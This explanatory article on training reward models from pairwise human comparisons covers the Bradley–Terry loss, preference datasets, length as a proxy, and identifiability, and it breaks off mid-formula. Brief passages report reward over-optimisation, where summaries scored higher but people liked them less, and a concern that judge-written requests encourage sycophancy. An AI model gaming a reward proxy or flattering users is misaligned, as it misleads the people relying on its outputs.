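# Learning to judge quality from pairwise human comparisons: what the training data must contain

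## What a pairwise comparison records and how a model learns from it

A pairwise comparison records that a person judged one item better than another in a given context. Researchers gather thousands of these comparisons into a preference dataset and train a model on it to judge items that nobody has compared yet. Developers of language models use this method to find out which answers people prefer and to train their models to give such answers.

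Lambert gives a small example in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models with human feedback. The request is "What is the capital of France?" Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator, the person judging the answers, chooses B. The record then consists of the request, the winning answer and the losing answer, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write as a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The triplet does not record the annotator's reason, which may have been that the extra facts seemed useful or just that the longer answer looked more thorough.

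### Why people compare instead of scoring

Annotators can choose between two items without sharing a scale. If they instead score each item out of five, one annotator's 4 may be another's 3, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and that contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

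They also tested how well a model learns from each kind of feedback, using a computer program in place of the human judge so that every answer was correct. Comparisons worked much better than exact scores on the robot tasks, but neither had a consistent advantage on the Atari games. They attribute the robot result to the wide variation in the size of the rewards, which makes an exact score hard to predict even when it contains no error. The case for comparisons therefore rests partly on people giving them more consistently than scores and partly on models fitting them more easily.

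Judging an output is also easier than producing one. Few people could steer the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues taught a robot the backflip with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Lambert makes the same point about text and adds that developers turn to preferences when a question has no correct answer. His example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

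Psychologists had relied on comparisons long before. In 1927 Louis Thurstone set out a theory of them in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, where one example is an observer who compares specimens of handwriting for excellence. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural or chemical because the law did not depend on the answer. The process varies from one occasion to the next, so the better specimen does not win every time, and the share of times it wins indicates how far apart the two specimens lie on a scale of excellence. The scale requires no physical measurement. Thurstone later called the unit of such a scale "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that the law still provides checks of internal consistency. For example, the distance from the first specimen to the third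 should roughly equal the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third.

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most reward models now use, in "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs". The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same model in 1929, for ranking chess players. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later review of the field, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications.

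### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of each choice. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x. Then

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns a gap of zero into one half. Suppose the longer Paris answer has a score of 1.2 and the shorter one 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731. The model therefore predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the longer answer, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other.

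The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73% as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and adding any constant to all the scores for one request changes no predictions. The constant can differ between requests, so a score of 1.2 for an answer about Paris and 0.9 for a poem about a goldfish doesn't show that the answer about Paris is better, because no comparison set the two against each other. Doubling the scores from 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4 does change the prediction, because the gap grows to 2 and the prediction rises to 88%.

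In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the computer searches for scores under which the recorded choices would have been probable. For a record in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

with the natural logarithm. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset.

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss |
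|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

With the scores above, the Paris record has a loss of 0.31. The loss would have been 1.31 if the annotator had chosen the short answer. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes the scores.

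Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and left out pairs that the judge could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however large the difference between the clips is. This caps the predicted probability that the judge prefers either clip at 95%. The formula is still an assumption about how people choose, and Pukdee and colleagues work out what the fit recovers when real choices do not follow it.

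The original Bradley-Terry model estimates a separate score for each item. A model fitted to comparisons of eight handwriting specimens can't score a ninth until someone compares it with the others. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an extension by A. Springall that calculates each score as a weighted sum of the item's measured properties and estimates the weights from the comparisons. This version can score a new item once someone measures its properties.

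A reward model works the same way but uses a neural network instead of the weighted sum. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a language model that could already write summaries and added a layer that outputs a single number. The network scores each answer separately, taking the request and that answer as input. Reward models are the most common kind of learned judge, a term for any model that learns to reproduce human choices. Some others take in both items at once and name a winner.

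The same network scores every item, so training on the choice of the longer Paris answer also shifts the scores of poems and tax advice. The model could not judge anything new without this sharing. But if the network has some internal measure of length, training on this record can make length count for more in every score.

### From robot clips to language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that learning from comparisons required little enough human feedback to be practical for modern neural networks. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to text, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022),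 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to the requests customers typed into an early OpenAI system, from stories to brainstorming lists. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on it to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Labelers in that project ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass (it memorised the data instead of learning something general). They solved this by treating all the pairs from one request as a single training example and dividing the loss by the number of pairs.

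In both projects the main purpose of the reward model was to supply the reward when another model was trained. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open, Ouyang and colleagues first shifted the scores so that answers written by their own labelers averaged zero. Both teams also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

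R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π is the probability the language model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, an answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model loses about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. With an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising hard enough led to summaries that scored higher but that people liked less.

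A learned judge can also rank items, for example by scoring many candidate summaries so that a program can keep the best. It can also evaluate models or the prompts that people write for them. Ouyang and colleagues report in a footnote that two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before requests to GPT-3. The winning text was the one whose answers got the highest reward-model score. Comparisons can also rank models without a learned judge. On the public leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between two models' answers or call a tie. Lambert reports that in 2026 Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies.

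### Agreement with people, and value

Developers usually report how good a learned judge is as pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it agrees with the recorded choice. Random guessing gives 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labelers whose choices they had learned from and 69.6% on labelers whose choices they had never seen. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. Accuracy counts a narrow win as much as a wide one and does not show what produced the agreement. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers want a good language model, train it on a reward that stands in for human preference, and then check the reward model by another measure.

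The judgement is meant to be about value, which is how good the item is for the purpose at hand. Stiennon and colleagues took the value of a summary to be how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. A surface feature is an easily detected property, such as length or list formatting, that may accompany value but is not itself value. A proxy is whatever a learned judge responds to in place of value, and it can be a surface feature.

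Stiennon and colleagues found that length affected their reward model's scores in a way that it did not affect human judgements. They had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. Their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits made the summary shorter, though, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. This difference barely showed in the overall figures. The model still did better than chance on the shortened summaries, so it was not just measuring length. People were also less reliable on these summaries, so human choices are not a perfect standard either.

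Length can still matter. The same researchers point out that a shorter or a longer summary may be better, depending on how much coverage one is willing to give up for brevity. Someone filling in a crossword wants only "Paris", while a traveller may welcome a mention of the Eiffel Tower. Context is everything the right ranking depends on besides the two items: the request, the purpose, the user and the stated criteria. The Paris record contains the request but no information about the user, so a model cannot learn from that record alone that the crossword solver and the traveller need different answers.

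If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, a score that rises with length can fit the choices as well as a score that rises with value. The training loss then doesn't distinguish the two scores, and neither does pairwise accuracy on more data of the same kind. The information that makes the score follow value has to come from the comparisons themselves and from what people record along with them.

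## How a dataset of comparisons is built

The builder of a preference dataset chooses requests, obtains two or more answers to each, pairs the answers, tells human judges how to choose between them, records the choices and removes those that look unreliable. These decisions determine how the answers in a pair differ and which differences sway the human judges. A learned judge depends on those differences because the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the gap between the two answers' scores. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the model can't learn from the comparisons whether to reward or penalise politeness.

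Four recent datasets were built in different ways. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people born in 75 countries rate chatbot answers, to study disagreement about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with a similar aim but a different method of producing the answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia hired specialists to judge answers about science, answers about code and answers in 13 languages other than English. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI mostly used existing pairs. They gathered 40 million of them and used people and language models to separate the good labels from the bad.

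| Dataset | Built by | Size | Source of the answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 27,172 turns of conversation | 21 models | 1,500 people |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 233,319 choices | One model | 3,603 people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | 17 models | Over 6,400 people |
| SynPref-40M | Liu and colleagues | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Over 40 earlier datasets | Mostly AI, with people checking a small part |

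### Choosing the requests

Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, and the request affects which differences between them matter. People who ask for the capital of France mainly want the right city, while people who ask whether abortion is wrong care about the values in the answer and disagree about them. Kirk and colleagues wanted this disagreement in their data, so they asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about a subject that divided the participant's community. Participants wrote all the messages themselves.

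Zhang and colleagues used both fixed requests and requests that participants wrote. A Meta language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, produced 1,146 fixed requests in English, and professionals translated them into the other languages. Fixed requests let researchers see how different people judge the same answers, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests in the dataset. But the instructions to Llama ruled out politics, physical health and human rights, among other subjects, so disagreement about those can enter the data only through the requests that participants wrote.

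Wang and colleagues drew on two public collections of conversations between real users and chatbots, and sampled them by topic, difficulty and language. About 46% of their pairs are general, 12% concern science and mathematics, 22% code, and 20% are in languages other than English. Liu and colleagues could only use requests that earlier builders had collected. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of their data and creative writing 4%, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Their reward models have therefore learned much more about judging code than about judging stories.

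### Producing candidate answers

Nearly all the answers in these datasets come from language models. Because a model picks each word partly at random, it can produce several different answers to the same request. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are.

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on the method, Lambert says the answers should come from the model that the developer is training or a closely related one. Each model has its own tendencies, and comparisons of other models' answers may not cover those of the model in training. He also points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternatives. A judge can prefer one answer to a mathematics question even if all of them are wrong.

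Builders can also prompt a model to produce two responses that differ in a chosen property. Lambert asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that rule. The poem that follows the rule is labeled the winner, so neither a person nor an AI has to judge the pair. In his example, the other poem was also worse written, so the two differed in more than the chosen property.

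PRISM and Community Alignment differ most at this step. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, up to four of the 21 models answer. The models come from different companies and differ in size, ability, style and how readily they refuse. Kirk and colleagues told every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not influence the ratings. A reward model trained on PRISM therefore has less opportunity to learn to favour long answers, but also less evidence about when a long answer is worth reading. From the second turn on, the participant's favourite model supplies both answers. These are more alike in style and content, and participants gave them closer scores.

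In Community Alignment, one Llama model writes all four answers in every turn, so no choice can reflect a preference for one company's model over another's. Choices in PRISM can, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models memorised such differences between models.

### When the answers are too alike

Zhang and colleagues argue that existing datasets cannot reveal how people's values differ, because the answers people compare hardly differ in values. They imagine a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, both groups have to choose among those, and the comparisons don't capture this difference.

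To find out whether models are this uniform, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely along both. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they almost always leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends, a region that contained only 41% of the people. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably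 make the values more varied.

The gap between people and models is real but probably smaller than it appears from the 41% figure, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, one of the four in each set. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default usually duplicated one end of the scale. With them included, people's preferences shift towards self-expression, although many people still fall at the survival end and the spread from traditional to secular-rational remains.

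Their second experiment tested what a model can learn from such answers. They took the opening requests from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers:

- answers that one Llama model wrote independently of each other;
- the original PRISM answers, from 21 models;
- answers that one Llama model wrote together, after the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

They call the third method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes a second answer of that kind less likely. The labels in this experiment came from an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, not people. It chose whichever answer better expressed a given value, so the preference to be learned was the same for all three sets. The researchers then trained models on each set and had the same judge compare the trained models with the original. A win rate of 50% means training made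 no difference. The table gives the results for the smaller of two Llama models after direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Value to be learned | One model, independent answers | 21 models | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
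| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

With every method that changed the models' weights, training on answers written together gave win rates between 55% and 96%. These answers did not help in one case where the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples of survival answers instead of changing its weights. It won 43% of the time with examples written together and 49% with examples from the 21 models. Zhang and colleagues write that the standard methods fail on independently written answers, which is slightly overstated because their table includes a 68% win rate. But 21 models often provided little more usable variety than one, so the number of models used to build a dataset is a poor guide to how much its answers differ.

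Because the same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment measures what a model can learn from the answers, not whether people would like the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also concede that they showed the benefit only for these two dimensions. The instruction to provide diverse values does not ensure that the answers will differ in accuracy or depth.

In Community Alignment, Llama wrote three of the four first-turn answers together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns it wrote all four together. With this kind of sampling, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% on the survey's requests, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The default answer came from a separate instruction to keep answers short, so in first turns it may also stand out by its length.

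### Pairing the answers

When a person picks one answer out of four, the choice gives three pairs, each with the chosen answer preferred to one of the others. It doesn't show how the other three rank. Rating all four answers separately can give up to six pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues counted about 57,900 pairs in the version of PRISM they used for training, which has about 1,400 users and 27,200 turns. They counted about 137,000 in the balanced English subset of Community Alignment, which has only about 770 users but 45,800 turns, with three pairs per turn. PRISM's conversations contain about 19,200 turns after the first, each with at most one pair, so at least two thirds of its pairs must come from first turns, where users compare responses from different models.

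The published sizes are not directly comparable, because each of the 233,319 "comparisons" in Community Alignment is a choice among four answers. Pairing the winner with each of the other three answers would give about 700,000 pairs. These carry less information than 700,000 separate judgements would, because the three pairs from each choice share a winner and a judge, much like the pairs that Ouyang and colleagues took from a single ranking.

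The two answers also differ in their position on the screen. If the better models appeared more often on the left, or if judges favoured the first answer they read, position would predict the choice. Wang and colleagues checked for this by averaging all the choices on their scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average was −0.003, so neither position had an overall advantage.

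### Instructions and judges

The instructions given to judges change which differences between answers count. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no definition of a good answer. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. Wang and colleagues gave judges guidelines. Judges of code had to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments and followed an established style, and judges working in other languages had to penalise answers in the wrong language. A learned judge that rewards comments in code is following these criteria, even though a program could count the comments.

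Wang and colleagues let the judges for HelpSteer3 search the internet but banned them from using language models. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues allowed both. Language models wrote a guideline for each pair, and people used search engines to check facts and a language model to run code and see whether it worked. People still had to make the final decision, and Liu and colleagues count the result as human annotation, though the judges had a good deal of AI assistance.

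Companies seldom publish the instructions they give annotators. OpenAI released the full set for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted it, but Lambert recovered the document and hosts a copy.

Recruitment determines whose preferences the data contains. Kirk and colleagues paid English-speaking participants £9 an hour through the recruitment site Prolific. They matched their British and American samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and balanced the rest across world regions. Overall, the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues hired through a labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour and had difficulty recruiting the representative sample they had planned. Many people over 55 needed help with the software by video call, and 69% of the Indian participants were men. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected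 a subset of 2,215 people that they could balance by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

Wang and colleagues sought expert judges for HelpSteer3. People judging science answers needed a relevant degree, those judging code needed experience as software engineers, and those judging multilingual answers had to be fluent in the language. Older datasets relied on far fewer people. Zhang and colleagues note that 28 annotators made most of the choices in HH, a set of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022.

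Expert judgement costs money and takes planning. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches to refine the task and usually discards more of the early data than the later data.

### Recording the choice

The simplest record of a comparison shows only which option won. Many projects also ask raters how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie, which Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Developers usually reduce either scale to a winner and a loser before training.

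PRISM participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. A researcher can turn these ratings into rankings and still know how strong each preference was. Kirk and colleagues accept two drawbacks, which are that the task demands more thought and that one person's 80 may not match another's.

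HelpSteer3 judges had six grades, from much worse to much better, and a seventh option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. They could not declare a tie, but the average of several judges' grades can round to zero, which amounts to one. Wang and colleagues publish those pairs but leave them out of training, which discards useful evidence. If judges rate a long answer and a short one as equally good, that suggests the extra length did not improve the answer. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, would keep that evidence.

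The recorded strength also depends on who supplies it. The company Scale AI handled the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3, where the most common grades were fairly strong preferences for one answer or the other. The company Translated handled the multilingual part, where grades clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its judges to take firmer positions, or that the multilingual requests were easier, making the models' answers closer in quality. Either way, a model that learned from the strength of preference would treat the two parts differently.

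In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who judges the answers also wrote most of the requests. Lambert reports a concern that this encourages sycophancy, because people may favor answers that agree with what they have just written. Having a second person judge the answers would avoid this but make a live conversation impractical.

### Checking and filtering

Zhang and colleagues put attention tests into the training that every participant completed. In one test, the request is for a school science essay, but only one answer is an essay. The others are a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. They dropped people who failed twice, and auditors read a sample of participants' explanations for signs of copying or AI use. In total, they removed more than 350 people. Attention tests catch people who aren't reading, but a careful reader who always prefers the longer answer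 would pass.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, discarded the pair if anyone called both answers invalid, and kept the three judgements closest to each other. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded. If five judges give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are 1, 2 and 3, so the recorded score is 2, "Response 2 is better", although two of the five judges preferred the first answer. The filter removes minority opinions as well as careless judgements, since both look like outliers.

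The Skywork pipeline was built to check millions of pairs with limited human labour. In the first stage, people verified one set of labels (the gold set) and language models produced another (the silver set). Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set and searched the unchecked pool for pairs that resembled its mistakes. For each gold pair on which the model gave the human choice a probability p, they retrieved

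k = 8 similar pairs if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A wrong prediction thus brought in eight new pairs, a hesitant correct one at p = 0.6 brought in four, and a confident one at p = 0.9 only one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in front of them as examples. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

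The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could keep that label without being judged again. Otherwise, language models judged it again. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, and kept pairs on which that model and at least one of the other automatic judges agreed with the original label. This costs less than human checking, but if the original label and the reward models' judgements all reflect a preference for the same surface feature, nothing in the process flags the pair.

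Liu and colleagues measured the effect of human checking by training reward models on differently checked data and averaging their benchmark scores. In the first round, checking by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples gave 0.9 points more than showing them none. In a separate test of ways to organise the human work, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, people who also had AI-written guidelines by 1.1, and people with the full protocol and its tools by 3.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from helping people check the answers, since unaided people did only slightly better than the language models had in the first test.

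### How often judges agree

Two people following the same instructions often choose differently. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues report agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

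The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap twice as wide counts four times as much. HelpSteer3 scores 0.890 overall and 0.857 in its multilingual part. These values are very high, partly because the researchers had already removed outlying judgements and pairs with large disagreements, so two new judges would probably agree less.

Liu and colleagues separate objective tasks from subjective ones in the Skywork data. In their analysis of human agreement, people working alone score 81% on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones, language models alone score 75% and 63%, and the combined process scores 93% and 84%. The drop on subjective tasks is largest for language models alone. The language models classified about a quarter of the pairs as subjective.

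### How much human data is public

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, though in his lecture he says "very few" do and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Human preference data released without a model is easier to find. PRISM, Community Alignment and HelpSteer3-Preference are public, each with a detailed account of how it was collected. Together they contain about 301,000 human choices by their builders' counts, or about 1% of the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork models.

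AI models labelled many of the other public datasets. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023, but Wang and colleagues object that it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A judge trained on these labels can learn the same preference. According to Lambert, many teams new to the method still use AI labels or a ready-made reward model instead of human data, because collecting human choices is expensive and difficult.

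## What comparison data can and cannot determine

Comparison data can leave open what the judges were responding to, even if every judge reads carefully and the filters catch every mistake. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model that responds only to colour fits this data perfectly, but it may later score a small red box above a large blue one.

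### Value and length in one equation

The same problem arises with answers of different lengths. Suppose that in each pair one answer is better and one is longer. Let v be +1 if the first answer is the better one and −1 if the second is, and let l be +1 or −1 in the same way for the longer one. Assume that the log-odds of a choice, meaning the natural logarithm of its odds, are

log( P(first chosen) / P(second chosen) ) = a·v + b·l.

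In the Bradley–Terry model, the right-hand side is the difference between the two scores, where a is the weight on value and b is the weight on length. If judges ignore length and pick the better answer 90% of the time, their odds of picking it are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so the true weights are a = 2.20 and b = 0.

If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, v and l are always equal and the right-hand side becomes (a + b)·v. The choices then determine that a + b = 2.20, but not how to divide it between value and length.

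| a (value) | b (length) | Chance of choosing the better answer when it is longer | Chance when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 3.20 | −1.00 | 90% | 99% |

All four rows have the same average training loss, 0.325, which is the lowest possible for choices this random. A million more pairs of the same kind would determine the sum more precisely but would not help determine how it is split.

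The training procedure therefore determines how the 2.20 is split between value and length. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them equally and they end at 1.10 each. If the network happens to represent length twice as strongly as value, so that length enters the equation as ±2, the same procedure applied to the same judges' preferences gives length four fifths of the 2.20. The model then picks the better answer only 21% of the time when that answer is shorter.

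### Conflict pairs

A conflict pair is a comparison in which the better item lacks the surface feature. Here, the better answer is the shorter one, and the log-odds of choosing it are a − b. If judges pick it 90% of the time, then a − b = 2.20. Since a + b = 2.20 as well, a = 2.20 and b = 0. If they picked it only 70% of the time, b would be 0.67, because the judges themselves would be giving some weight to length.

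The precision of b depends mostly on the number of conflict pairs. Since b is half the difference between two log-odds, its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is approximately

SE(b) = ½ √( 1/(0.09·n₁) + 1/(0.09·n₂) ),

where n₁ is the number of ordinary pairs, n₂ is the number of conflict pairs, and 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1.

| Conflict pairs among 1,000 | Standard error of b | Accuracy of a judge that follows only length |
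|---|---|---|
| 0 | b is undetermined | 90% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 74% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 50% |

With 100 conflict pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.34 either side of the estimate. With 10 it extends about 1.04, which is too wide to be much use. A model with b = 1.04 and a = 1.16 would pick the better answer in only 53% of conflict pairs. The formula also understates the uncertainty for samples this small. The judges have a 35% chance of picking the better answer in all ten pairs, which would make the best-fitting value of a − b infinite.

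Adding ordinary pairs hardly reduces the standard error. With 100 conflict pairs, it would fall only from 0.176 to 0.167 even if the number of ordinary pairs were unlimited. Replacing 100 of the ordinary pairs with conflict pairs would lower it to 0.13.

Accuracy over all pairs does little to reveal that a judge follows length instead of value. A judge that follows value scores 90% on every row of the table. With 100 conflict pairs, the judge that follows only length scores 82%, which could easily pass for a good result because it is higher than the rate at which the InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other. On the conflict pairs alone, the judge that follows value scores 90% and the judge that follows length scores 10%.

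In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the texts a person compares as the treatment in a trial and the person's choice as the outcome. Their condition of latent positivity requires every combination of the features that affect the choice to have some chance of occurring. If two features always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects, and if they are strongly correlated, reliable estimates need a lot of data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also assume that these features capture everything about the texts that matters to the judge, and that no unrecorded trait of the judge affects both the texts and the choice.

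The equation above assumes that length has the same weight for every request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that effects are usually so simple, and point out that the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing. If all the conflict pairs in a dataset were summaries, they would determine the weight of length for summaries but not for stories. Conflict pairs for length may also fail to separate value from another feature, such as list formatting, if the better answer always has that feature.

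### What unlimited data leaves open

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. With only ordinary pairs, a + b is identifiable, but a and b are not identifiable separately. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls all the reward functions that remain equally plausible the "feasible set". In this example, the set contains every choice of a and b that adds up to 2.20. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

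*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if people see everything relevant and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, their choice probabilities determine the total reward of every sequence of events, up to a constant. That is enough to work out the best behaviour. But the result assumes that the choice probabilities are known for every possible pair, including conflict pairs, and a real dataset may contain no conflict pairs.

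*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some tasks, error-free choices never contain enough information to find the best behaviour, even if every pair is compared. The value-and-length example shows why. If judges picked the better answer every time, conflict pairs would show only that a is larger than b. Weights of a = 1 and b = 0.9 would rank every pair correctly, even though they count length almost as much as value. When judges sometimes err, the rate of their errors shows how much each feature matters.

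The same work describes a problem with tasks that end on success or failure. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change which behaviour is best. For example, a robot that receives a small positive reward at every step may get a higher total by delaying the end of the task. Reward models for text largely avoid this problem because they usually give each finished answer one score.

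### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Pukdee and colleagues start from the records and ask what preferences they contain, without assuming that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. They define the preference distribution as

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) ),

where P(x, y, y′) is the probability of a record in which y beats y′ for request x. If A beats B in 90 records and B beats A in 10, the estimate of ω is 0.9. For a pair of answers that never meet in the data, ω is undefined, and any prediction about them comes from the model's assumptions.

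Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce ω only if the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A has to beat C at 9 to 1. No set of scores can fit a cycle in which C usually beats A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the scores do fit whenever the winner and the loser are drawn independently of each other for a given request. The fitted score is then

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ),

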